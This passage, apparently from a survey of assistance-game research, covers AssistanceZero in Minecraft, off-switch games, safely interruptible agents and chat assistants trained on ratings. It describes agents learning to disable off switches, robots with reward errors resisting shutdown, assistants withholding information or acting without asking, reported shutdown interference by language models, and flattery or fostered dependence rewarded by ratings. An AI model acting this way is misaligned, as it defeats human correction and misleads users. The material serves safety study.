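b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(h|s,θ)

An action is evidence about the goal only if people with different goals would take it with different probabilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on assistance games in which the players take turns, describes how the assistant's change in belief depends on the entire human policy as well as on the action the assistant saw.

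In the doorway example, suppose the shared reward is the sum of both parties' utilities, and the robot assigns equal probability to the person being willing or frightened. Pushing past a willing person is worth 7.2 and pushing past a frightened one is worth −23.8, so a push is worth −8.3 on average. Waiting is worth 7, so the robot waits. It would push only if it put the probability that the person was willing above 99.3%, and seeing people step back can't raise that estimate.

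A model-free learner can train on this problem too. The designers draw a θ for each training run and use it to calculate the reward, so the willing person and the frightened one no longer produce the same data. The assistant needs no reward signal after training, but someone has to decide before training which goals people might have and how people with each goal behave.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, an earlier paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, also treats the person's goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that its model treats the human as part of the environment, which leaves out the human's incentive to teach. The paperclip maker gives up 0.04 because they expect the robot to respond, and a fixed human policy π_H doesn't include that reasoning unless the designers build it in.

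Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduce the game to a single-agent problem, but the agent is an imaginary coordinator who gives instructions to both players. Solving that problem gives the best pair of policies, including the best way for the person to teach. An assistant that follows its policy from that pair will do well only if the real person follows the other one. Agents trained by self-play had the same difficulty in Overcooked.

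### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman studied small games in which neural networks learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with a range of goals closer to that of real users, so they built one in a Minecraft simulator.

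The player and the assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks. The player can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints and more than 20,000 possible actions, although most of them are impossible at any given moment. The reward is the fall in the distance d between the current structure and the goal, where d counts the blocks that somebody still has to place or break:

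R = d(s,θ) − d(s′,θ)

The builder and the assistant both get a reward of 1 for each correct block and -1 for each mistake. The assistant can do some useful work before it knows much about the design, such as digging out a foundation after the builder has outlined it. It needs to know the design in detail to add the last decorations.

In their first experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues represented the human with a fixed policy, a network trained to imitate recorded players. They trained assistants to work with this human model and tested them on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training.

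| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Blocks placed or broken by human model | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

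PPO learned easily to build a house when it could see the blueprint, so the building itself was not the obstacle.

### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in the reward. A reasonable guess about the house may still be wrong, and the return also includes every block the human model places or breaks afterwards. Suppose, as an invented example, that a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant is 70% sure of a block, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The human model then takes 200 more actions, each correct with probability 0.9. If these actions are independent and later rewards count in full, their total has a standard deviation of about 8.5. PPO would need to average about 450 such runs just to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.4, the same size as the average gain from placing the block. PPO's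 estimates of expected reward remove some of this noise, but they too depend on a goal the assistant can't see.

The clearest signal early in training discourages the assistant from building. An untrained assistant places and breaks blocks more or less at random, and most of these actions are wrong and lose reward. PPO quickly trains it to build little or nothing, so it has few chances to discover that a well-informed guess would earn reward. The black-box planner in the merging experiment got stuck in a similar way.

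To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn in a footnote that this "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous", because the assistant may gain by keeping the person from acting. Suppose a house needs ten more blocks, of which the person would place six. With the shared reward, the assistant gets 10 whoever places them. If only its own blocks count, it gets 4 by working alongside the person and 10 by standing in their way and placing all the blocks itself. They don't report that any assistant behaved like this, but this ordinary engineering fix for a noisy signal removes the assistant's reason to leave work to the person.

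### Separating prediction from action

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO had to learn both what the person was building and what to do about it at once from this noisy signal. AssistanceZero learns them separately. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

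AlphaZero's search requires the reward and the next state after each move. In the building game, the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero's network therefore uses the history so far to predict both the finished house, as a probability for each type of block at each position, and the person's next action. From the same history, it also outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward, as AlphaZero's network does.

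At each step of an imagined sequence, the search picks a promising action for the assistant and draws an action for the person from the network's prediction. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) p̂(θ|h′)

Here p̂(θ|h′) is the predicted probability of goal θ, given the history h′ that includes the imagined actions. If the network gives a position an 80% chance of being stone, laying stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 30%, it's worth −0.4, so the assistant does better to wait or do something else. The prediction changes as the imagined person acts, so the search can also find that a guess will be safer later.

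During training, the goal prediction learns from the real blueprint, the action prediction from the person's real moves, and the value estimate from the rewards that followed. The policy learns to copy the search's choices. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, building 27.3% of the house, so the search had helped through training, and the assistant's advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game.

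When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the best PPO assistant to predict the blueprint, its share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO had no search to turn a better prediction into better actions. In a separate test, AssistanceZero's share fell from 25.2% to −0.6% without memory, meaning that it did slightly more damage than building.

The comparison favours AssistanceZero in one respect, because its search can calculate exactly how the blocks change after any pair of actions. The planners in the merging experiment also had this advantage over PPO. The result is good evidence for planning with predictions of the person's goal and behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that some model-free method could solve the game.

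### Choosing a stand-in for the builder

The usefulness of an assistant trained with a human model is limited by how realistic that model is. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were theory-of-mind models, which learned to build the house efficiently through reinforcement learning. Three were black-box models that imitated recordings of 18 games played by five people, with an experienced player as assistant in half of the games. The other three used piKL, which starts from an imitation network and searches for actions that are both humanlike and good for finishing the house.

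Each model's score is its cross entropy, the average of −log π̂_H(h|s,θ) over the actions people actually took, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 1.89 means the model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 15%, and 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. The cross entropies in the table are for people building alone.

| Builder | Cross entropy | Share of house completed after 10 minutes |
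|---|---|---|
| Trained by PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, from the same recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reward-driven models built much faster than people and were very bad at predicting what people would do. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a game and it built too slowly. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with all eight builder models, those trained with the piKL models did best overall and those trained with the reward-driven models did worst.

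This result differs from the merging experiment, where the theory-of-mind planner did well even with drivers who broke its assumptions. That planner had fitted its driver's goals to driving data, while the PPO and AlphaZero builders used no human data. Even when we know what someone wants to build, they could place the hundreds of blocks in many different orders, and knowing people's habits helps predict which order they will choose.

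### Building with real people

For the user study, Laidlaw and colleagues retrained AssistanceZero with a piKL builder and compared it with an assistant whose training was modelled on the first stages of chatbot training. They first trained that assistant's network to predict the actions of simulated builders without seeing their goals, then used supervised fine-tuning to make it imitate the experienced human assistant in the recordings. In simulation, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26.0%.

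Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order, without being told which assistant was which. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5 on average, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and an expert human's 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05).

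Several participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody had programmed this response. People usually break a block because the blueprint has no block there, and since houses tend to have level walls, breaking one extra block is evidence that the neighbouring ones are also wrong.

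The low score for fine-tuning is weak evidence about chat assistants. The fine-tuning examples of a human assistant came from only nine games. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test the later stage of chatbot training that uses human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single step, such as a move to the left, in isolation.

The reward also omits things a builder might care about. θ is a blueprint that the researchers assigned, and the reward has no term for the player's effort or enjoyment. An assistant that built the whole house while the player stood by would therefore score perfectly, even if the player had wanted to build the roof.

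### Wrong assumptions about people and their goals

The most common objection to assistance games is that the assistant may have the wrong model of the human policy, π_H. The assistant uses this model to draw conclusions from a person's behaviour, so if the model is wrong, more observation can make the conclusions worse. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) examines people who are still learning what they like. A person repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards they don't know at first, and a robot tries to help them get a high total reward. Somebody new to a town, for example, may visit a café three times because they haven't found another yet. A robot that assumes they already know their own tastes will take the visits as proof of a preference and keep sending them there. A robot with this kind of wrong model can leave the person worse off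 than if they had no help.

One response is to test for the weakness directly. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) describes starting with an assistive robot trained to collaborate with one human policy, then searching for natural-looking human movements that make it fail. Another response is to train with a range of human models, as the cooking researchers did. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a human model with memory can represent a mixture of people with different skill levels.

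A more radical reply is to avoid inferring the goal at all. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose rewarding an assistant for the person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's own actions can affect what happens next. In their example, a person faces four closed doors. A robot that tries to infer which door the person wants settles on B, which is wrong. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a model-free version that can handle larger problems.

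Du and colleagues treat the person's actions as part of the transition function, as the doorway robot does, and their agent does not represent any human goal. However, their reward includes a term for the person's ability to affect the world, which is only a proxy for what the person wants. For example, opening the biscuit cupboard gives a person more options, but someone who has asked for help keeping to a diet would not want a robot to open it.

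Empowerment also avoids the failure of inference that occurs when the person's real goal isn't among those the assistant considers. The update for b(θ) is multiplicative, so a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Suppose the assistant believes the player wants a wall either three or four blocks high, but the player wants no wall and starts to break blocks. This is unlikely under both hypotheses, but if breaking a block is twice as likely when the player wants the lower wall, five broken blocks move the assistant from even odds to 32 to 1. The assistant is then 97% sure that the player wants a three-block wall, so it keeps building.

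AssistanceZero is less prone to this error because it predicts each position separately and can in principle represent any arrangement of blocks. It still can't represent a player who cares about something other than the final arrangement. Designers can include a broader range of goals, or have the assistant stop and ask when the person's actions are improbable under every goal it considers. Both measures help with mistakes that designers can foresee. The problem also weakens the argument, discussed in the next section, that a robot unsure of a person's wishes will let them switch it off.

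### When a helpful assistant has reason to hide information

Even an assistant that shares the person's reward can have a reason to keep information from them, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They consider games in which neither player can see everything, and ask whether the best assistant would ever choose an action that gives the person less information than an otherwise identical one.

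The first example supports the optimistic view. An assistant installs some software, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without error messages, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With error messages, the person runs it only when the software is there and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches error messages on. An assistant trained on a person's approval can have the opposite incentive, as with the chat assistants discussed later.

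The assistant's best policy can change if it knows something that it can't say. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion removes information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, some optimal pair of policies needs no such deletions. They add that messages take time to read and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

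An assistant may also mislead a person to learn what they want. In another example, a person has to choose between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which hardly matters to them. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and the assistant will have to make that choice for them later. If the assistant makes one of the two computers look as if it is built for graphics processors, the person's choice reveals this preference. The person could instead have used their choice to signal the preference through an agreed code, but people don't usually do this. This incentive to mislead disappears if the person and the assistant can talk to each other.

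The last case depends on human error. A command has two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. Suppose the person chooses each setting with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, the rule Dragan and Sadigh used. With the summary, the better setting looks worth 4, and the person picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average result of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73.1% of the time when it's worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it's worth 7. That average is only 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual.

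Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. But few users know the policy of the software they use, and the person choosing a computer acts on a false description. In each of these examples, the person gets a better result as measured by R. If they also mind being steered or misled, R has to include that, or the assistant will ignore it.

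### From building blocks to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chat assistant in the same way. The two players' messages would be their actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, shown to the user but not to the assistant. One language model would play the user. Another, which could also read the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden even from the user.

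An assistant trained like this would gain by asking questions, since its score depends on the whole conversation and it starts out unsure of the task. It would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the user's satisfaction. If the assistant left a bug that the user overlooked, a hidden test could still catch it.

Later work has mostly addressed other problems. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (presented in 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The assistant sees only the person's actions, and they measure its success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight. For language models, the overview *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by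 Ellis, Myers and colleagues.

In the outline for chat assistants, the hard part is building the simulated users and the judge. In Minecraft, the blueprint determines whether each block is right. A written task description settles much less, and a real user may want things that nobody wrote down, such as an answer short enough to read on a phone or the chance to solve the problem themselves. If the training descriptions leave these out, the judge can't reward them, and the assistant has no reason to ask about them.

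## Learning when a person can interrupt the agent

When a Minecraft player broke a block in a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero treated the correction as evidence about the blueprint. People also correct machines by stopping them or taking over the controls. If the agent is still learning, each interruption adds to its experience, and it may learn to avoid interruptions, to ignore them, or to take them as a sign that it was doing something wrong. Which of these it learns depends on details of the learning rule that ordinarily have no bearing on safety.

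### An interruption that changes the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which its designers consider more important, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Leaving aside the walk to the door, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its learning process treats the person's intervention as part of the transition function, as with the pedestrian who stepped back at the doorway.

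Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to apply the interruption to the agent's policy instead of its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, the agent temporarily follows an interruption policy π_INT, such as stopping all its motors. The probability that it takes action a in state s becomes

pₜ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − pₜ I(s)) π(a|s)

I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether situation s calls for an interruption, and pₜ is the probability at step t that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π comes to perform as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody will ever interrupt it again. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, with pₜ rising towards 1.

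Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not. In their counterexample, the agent can choose between two courses of action. The first earns 1 per step but passes through a state where a person may force the agent to do something that earns 0. The second earns 0.9 per step and never enters that state. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, the first is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state where the person can interrupt it.

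### How the update rules treat an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalize this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the standard one, P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that the agent actually carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can describe a person's override, a speed limit in software or a damaged motor.

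Q-learning and Sarsa both move the estimate Q(s,a) towards a target after each step, and here a is the action the agent carried out, whether or not it chose that action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms of Sarsa, which differ in how they fill in the next action a′:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the maximum being over a′

Virtual Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy

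Empirical Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), with a′ the action the agent carries out next

In an invented example, a robot can reach its goal through a corridor, where moving on earns 10 and standing still ends the run with nothing. A person in the corridor stops the robot half the time. The robot can also take a detour worth 8. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting and exploration.

When the person stops the robot, Q-learning updates the entry for standing still, because that is what the robot did. The entry for moving on stays at 10. The target for entering the corridor uses the larger of the two entries, so entering is also worth 10, and the robot takes the corridor however often somebody stops it. The Q-values converge to the solution of an equation that does not contain P_A, so they end up the same as in a world without overrides.

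Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot actually carried out next, which is moving on half the time and standing still otherwise. This makes entering the corridor worth 5, so the robot takes the detour. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the robot's own policy, which is to move on, so it gives the same result as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed the same change to make Sarsa safely interruptible.

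Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they earn, including the effect of interruptions. Evolution strategies do this by testing variations of a policy and moving towards those that earn more. This method also takes the detour. If the override depends on how the policy looks to an overseer, the method can also favour policies that avoid triggering it. Empirical Sarsa, by contrast, can only steer towards states where overrides reduce reward less.

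Researchers had thought that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it learns on-policy, from the behaviour of its current policy, or off-policy, from any behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns on-policy and still ignores overrides.

### What convergence requires

The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent keeps a separate table entry for each of a finite number of state–action pairs. The step sizes for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of one over the number of visits satisfies this, but the doorway robot's constant step size of 0.1 does not. Every pair must also occur infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa also requires random exploration to decrease to zero.

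Empirical Sarsa also requires its equations to have a solution, and sometimes they have none. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which an override replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action looks best, so the policy should raise the probability to 1. The override then makes another action look better.

A reliable stop button conflicts with the condition that every state-action pair keeps occurring. If a person stopped every push at the doorway, the robot would never learn what a push is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep pₜ below 1 during learning, which means that some presses of the button have no effect. Their proof works for the schedule pₜ = 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps. It also works for pₜ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state.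 With c = 1, one press in 100 would still fail after 10,000 visits. Few hospitals would accept either failure rate. The robot could avoid this problem by finishing its learning before anybody needs the button, but then it couldn't adapt to people who change.

### The off switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments in which an agent moves around a grid. In the off-switch environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points for reaching a goal beyond a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends at 100 steps. This interruption represents a person turning off a robot to prevent a collision with other workers. The agent can first step on a button that disables the interruption, but this takes longer.

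Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the button takes 15. The direct route earns 40 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −30. The route past the button always earns 35, so any method that counts reward from interrupted episodes will favour it. Leike and colleagues want the agent to ignore the button, so they judge the agent by a score it does not observe, which counts reward only in episodes without an interruption.

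The second test, also from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, places a flask of whisky on the agent's way to a gold coin. The coin is worth 50 and the whisky 5, but after drinking, the agent takes random actions most of the time and has trouble reaching the coin. Here, the designers want the agent to foresee that drinking will make it lose control of its actions.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on both tests. They used a smaller version of the whisky grid. Random steps reduce the agent's reward only slightly on a small grid, so they biased the drunken agent's random steps away from the coin.

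| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted on both tests. Q-learning values the drunken state as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin, so the whisky looks like 5 extra points. It values the corridor as if nobody would stop the agent, so pressing the button looks like a waste of steps. Assuming that the agent will stay in control does no harm in the corridor, but it leads the agent to drink the whisky and perform worse.

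The final policies agreed across training runs, although in the off-switch test individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt also used a constant step size for that test, because with a shrinking one the agent was extremely slow to learn how much reward it would lose from a permanent interruption. The convergence proofs don't cover a constant step size, so they don't strictly apply to this result, though it agrees with the theory.

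### Recording the override as part of the world

An algorithm could pass both tests if its designers recorded the two events differently. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning ignores an override only because it records the action the agent carried out. If the software instead records the action the agent chose, the override becomes part of the transition function:

P̃(s′|s,a) = Σ_c P_A(c|a,s) P(s′|s,c)

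Here a is the chosen action, c is the action the agent carries out, and P_A(c|a,s) is the probability that c replaces a. This is the folding formula from the first section, with an override in place of a pedestrian. If the designers record the drunken steps this way, Q-learning takes their consequences into account and avoids the whisky. But recording the off switch the same way gives Q-learning a reason to disable it. In the corridor example, choosing to move on would be worth 5, and the robot would take the detour.

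An override can be modeled as part of the environment only when it depends solely on the current state and what the policy would do in that state. If a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene, no transition function can represent that decision.

The distinction may depend on how a person stops the robot. Suppose a nurse presses a remote control that replaces the doorway robot's "forward" command with "stop", and the robot records "stop" as its action. Q-learning's update then leaves the value of going forward unchanged. If she blocks the robot with her hand instead, it records "forward" followed by no movement, and the value of going forward near her falls. The robot learns to avoid her, although she meant the same thing both times. Leike and colleagues' original corridor resembles the second case, because it holds the agent in place whichever direction the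 agent chooses.

### A decision to stop as evidence

An agent that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from them. If the nurse stops every push with the remote control, the robot's estimate for pushing stays at 8.5, and the robot will push again once she leaves. Orseau and Armstrong aimed to keep interruptions from distorting a task whose reward is already correct, but at the doorway the reward was wrong, and the best available sign of that was that the nurse pressed the button.

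*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's decision whether to switch off a robot as evidence of what the robot's action is worth to that person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. As in an assistance game, the robot aims to maximize the person's utility.

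A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the better of the other two options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks that U, the value of its action, is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the person stops the action when U is −20, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore gains 4 in expectation by leaving its off switch working.

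Now suppose the robot treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment and predicts only that they allow the action 80% of the time, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than acting at once, so the robot bypasses the switch. The robot predicts the frequency of stops correctly, but it misses the connection between the stop and U, so it treats a stop as a random event that carries no information about U.

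The assistance games in the previous section treated the person as part of the environment and still kept that connection. A model-free learner could also learn to wait here if its training reward were U, because its average reward would be 8 for waiting and only 4 for acting.

The argument for waiting weakens as the person makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10, the person in the example allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12%, so waiting is worth 5.4, still more than the 4 from acting. With β = 20, those rates are 62% and 27%, waiting is worth 3.9, and the robot acts without asking. The argument also weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that U is 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for the person with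 β = 10 is worth 7.2.

When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[dπ_H/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

π_H is the probability that the person allows the action, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The second is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of error, on the grounds that the normal distribution and this model of mistakes are usually unrealistic.

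Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it then defers more but is less useful.

### Wrong rewards and private knowledge

The inequality assumes that the true values of the actions are among those the robot considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where this assumption can fail. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. In the example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54 instead.

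A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever it believes about the person. Ordering it to shut down partway does not help, because it calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. The order may convince it that the person has the second set of preferences, but that only raises its estimate to 54. In 5% of cases the person loses 50, which lowers their average result by 2.5. No outcome earns them more than 2, so whatever orders they give, they do worse on average than with no robot.

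If programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. This gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coded stop may choose a route on which nobody can give the order. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it expected from carrying on. A trivial reward or penalty for taking the other route then determined whether the robot avoided the button.

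Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, not on the whole reward function and prior being right. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. A Q-learner that records forced shutdowns as its own actions similarly lacks an incentive to avoid them, because overrides give it no reason to change its route. Carey's robot plans around the override because its model includes the override. In this case, leaving the person's intervention out of the agent's calculations makes the agent easier to stop.

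Another assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

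| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though the assistant's reward is correct and the person is rational.

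Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often. However, if either party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. They also note that the original result requires that asking for the person's attention be no burden, which is a strong assumption for a robot that might ask at every doorway.

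### From tables to large networks

The convergence results require that each value has its own table entry and that the agent revisits every entry infinitely often. In a neural network, all the values share the same weights, so an update after an interruption can change the estimates for situations that involve no interruption. An agent that uses a large network will also never visit most of its possible states. Deep versions of Q-learning still use the target that ignores overrides, but their values are no longer guaranteed to converge to it.

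Policy-gradient methods, including the PPO used in many of the earlier experiments, learn from the return that followed each action, including any reward lost to an interruption. If the software records the action the agent chose, and the override depends only on that action and the state, the gradient is correct for an environment that includes the interruptions. Training then makes the agent more likely to press the button in the corridor. Leike and colleagues therefore list policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though they add that a simple modification can sometimes help. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safe.

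The experimental evidence is limited. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. An override made the agent mostly carry out the actions its policy made least likely. Q-learning ignored the override and always chose the action that earns 1, for an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the action that earns −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions that earn 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor adapted to it. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

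Leike and colleagues tested two agents with large neural networks, one of them a deep variant of Q-learning. Neither behaved as intended across the environments where the reward left out part of what the designers wanted. But the interruption in the off-switch corridor was built into the environment's transitions, so the test doesn't show whether a deep Q-learner would ignore a true override.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report that some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down in test scenarios, in some cases despite instructions to allow it. These results can't settle which update rule is safer. Before anybody interrupts a language model, it has already been trained on a lot of text about machines being switched off, so its behaviour may come more from that text than from any interruption during training.

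## Chat assistants trained on their users' reactions

The language models behind chat assistants first learn from large amounts of text. Developers then train them further, often by reinforcement learning, and part of the reward can come from users pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings let people report how much they minded what the assistant did, which is information the doorway robot lacked. But users rate a message after it has affected them, so the assistant can also earn a high rating by changing the user.

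### A conversation as a decision process

Let c be the conversation so far and z the user's state of mind, including their mood, beliefs and wishes. The assistant's action a is its next message. After reading it, the user is in a new state of mind z′, sends a reply h and gives a rating ρ(z′,c,a). The assistant can't observe z, so write b(z|c) for the probability of each state of mind given the conversation. Averaging over what the assistant can't observe gives the probability of each reply and the expected rating:

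P̃(h|c,a) = Σ_z b(z|c) Σ_z′ P(z′|z,c,a) π_H(h|z′,c,a)

r̃(c,a) = Σ_z b(z|c) Σ_z′ P(z′|z,c,a) ρ(z′,c,a)

This is the folding step from the first section, with the user's state of mind as part of the transition. A message can raise r̃ because it is good by the user's existing standards, or because it moves the user to a z′ in which they rate more generously. Training receives only the rating, so it can't distinguish these cases. The table-setting robot had to calculate its effect on a person's beliefs to exploit their trust, but a model-free assistant can learn similar behaviour without that calculation, just because messages with such effects preceded high ratings.

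In an invented example, a student asks an assistant for comments on ten essays and rates each reply from 0 to 10. Honest criticism gets a 6 every time. Flattery gets an 8 for the first five essays, but the student then receives a bad mark and rates it 2 for the rest. A third policy is to begin by persuading the student that they can't judge their own writing. That first reply gets only a 4, but the student comes to depend on the assistant and rates every later reply 9.

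| Assistant's policy | Rating of first reply | Total over ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 6 | 60 |
| Flattery | 8 | 50 |
| Making the student dependent | 4 | 85 |

Training on single replies favours flattery, and training on all ten favours dependence. Neither favours the criticism that would improve the student's writing.

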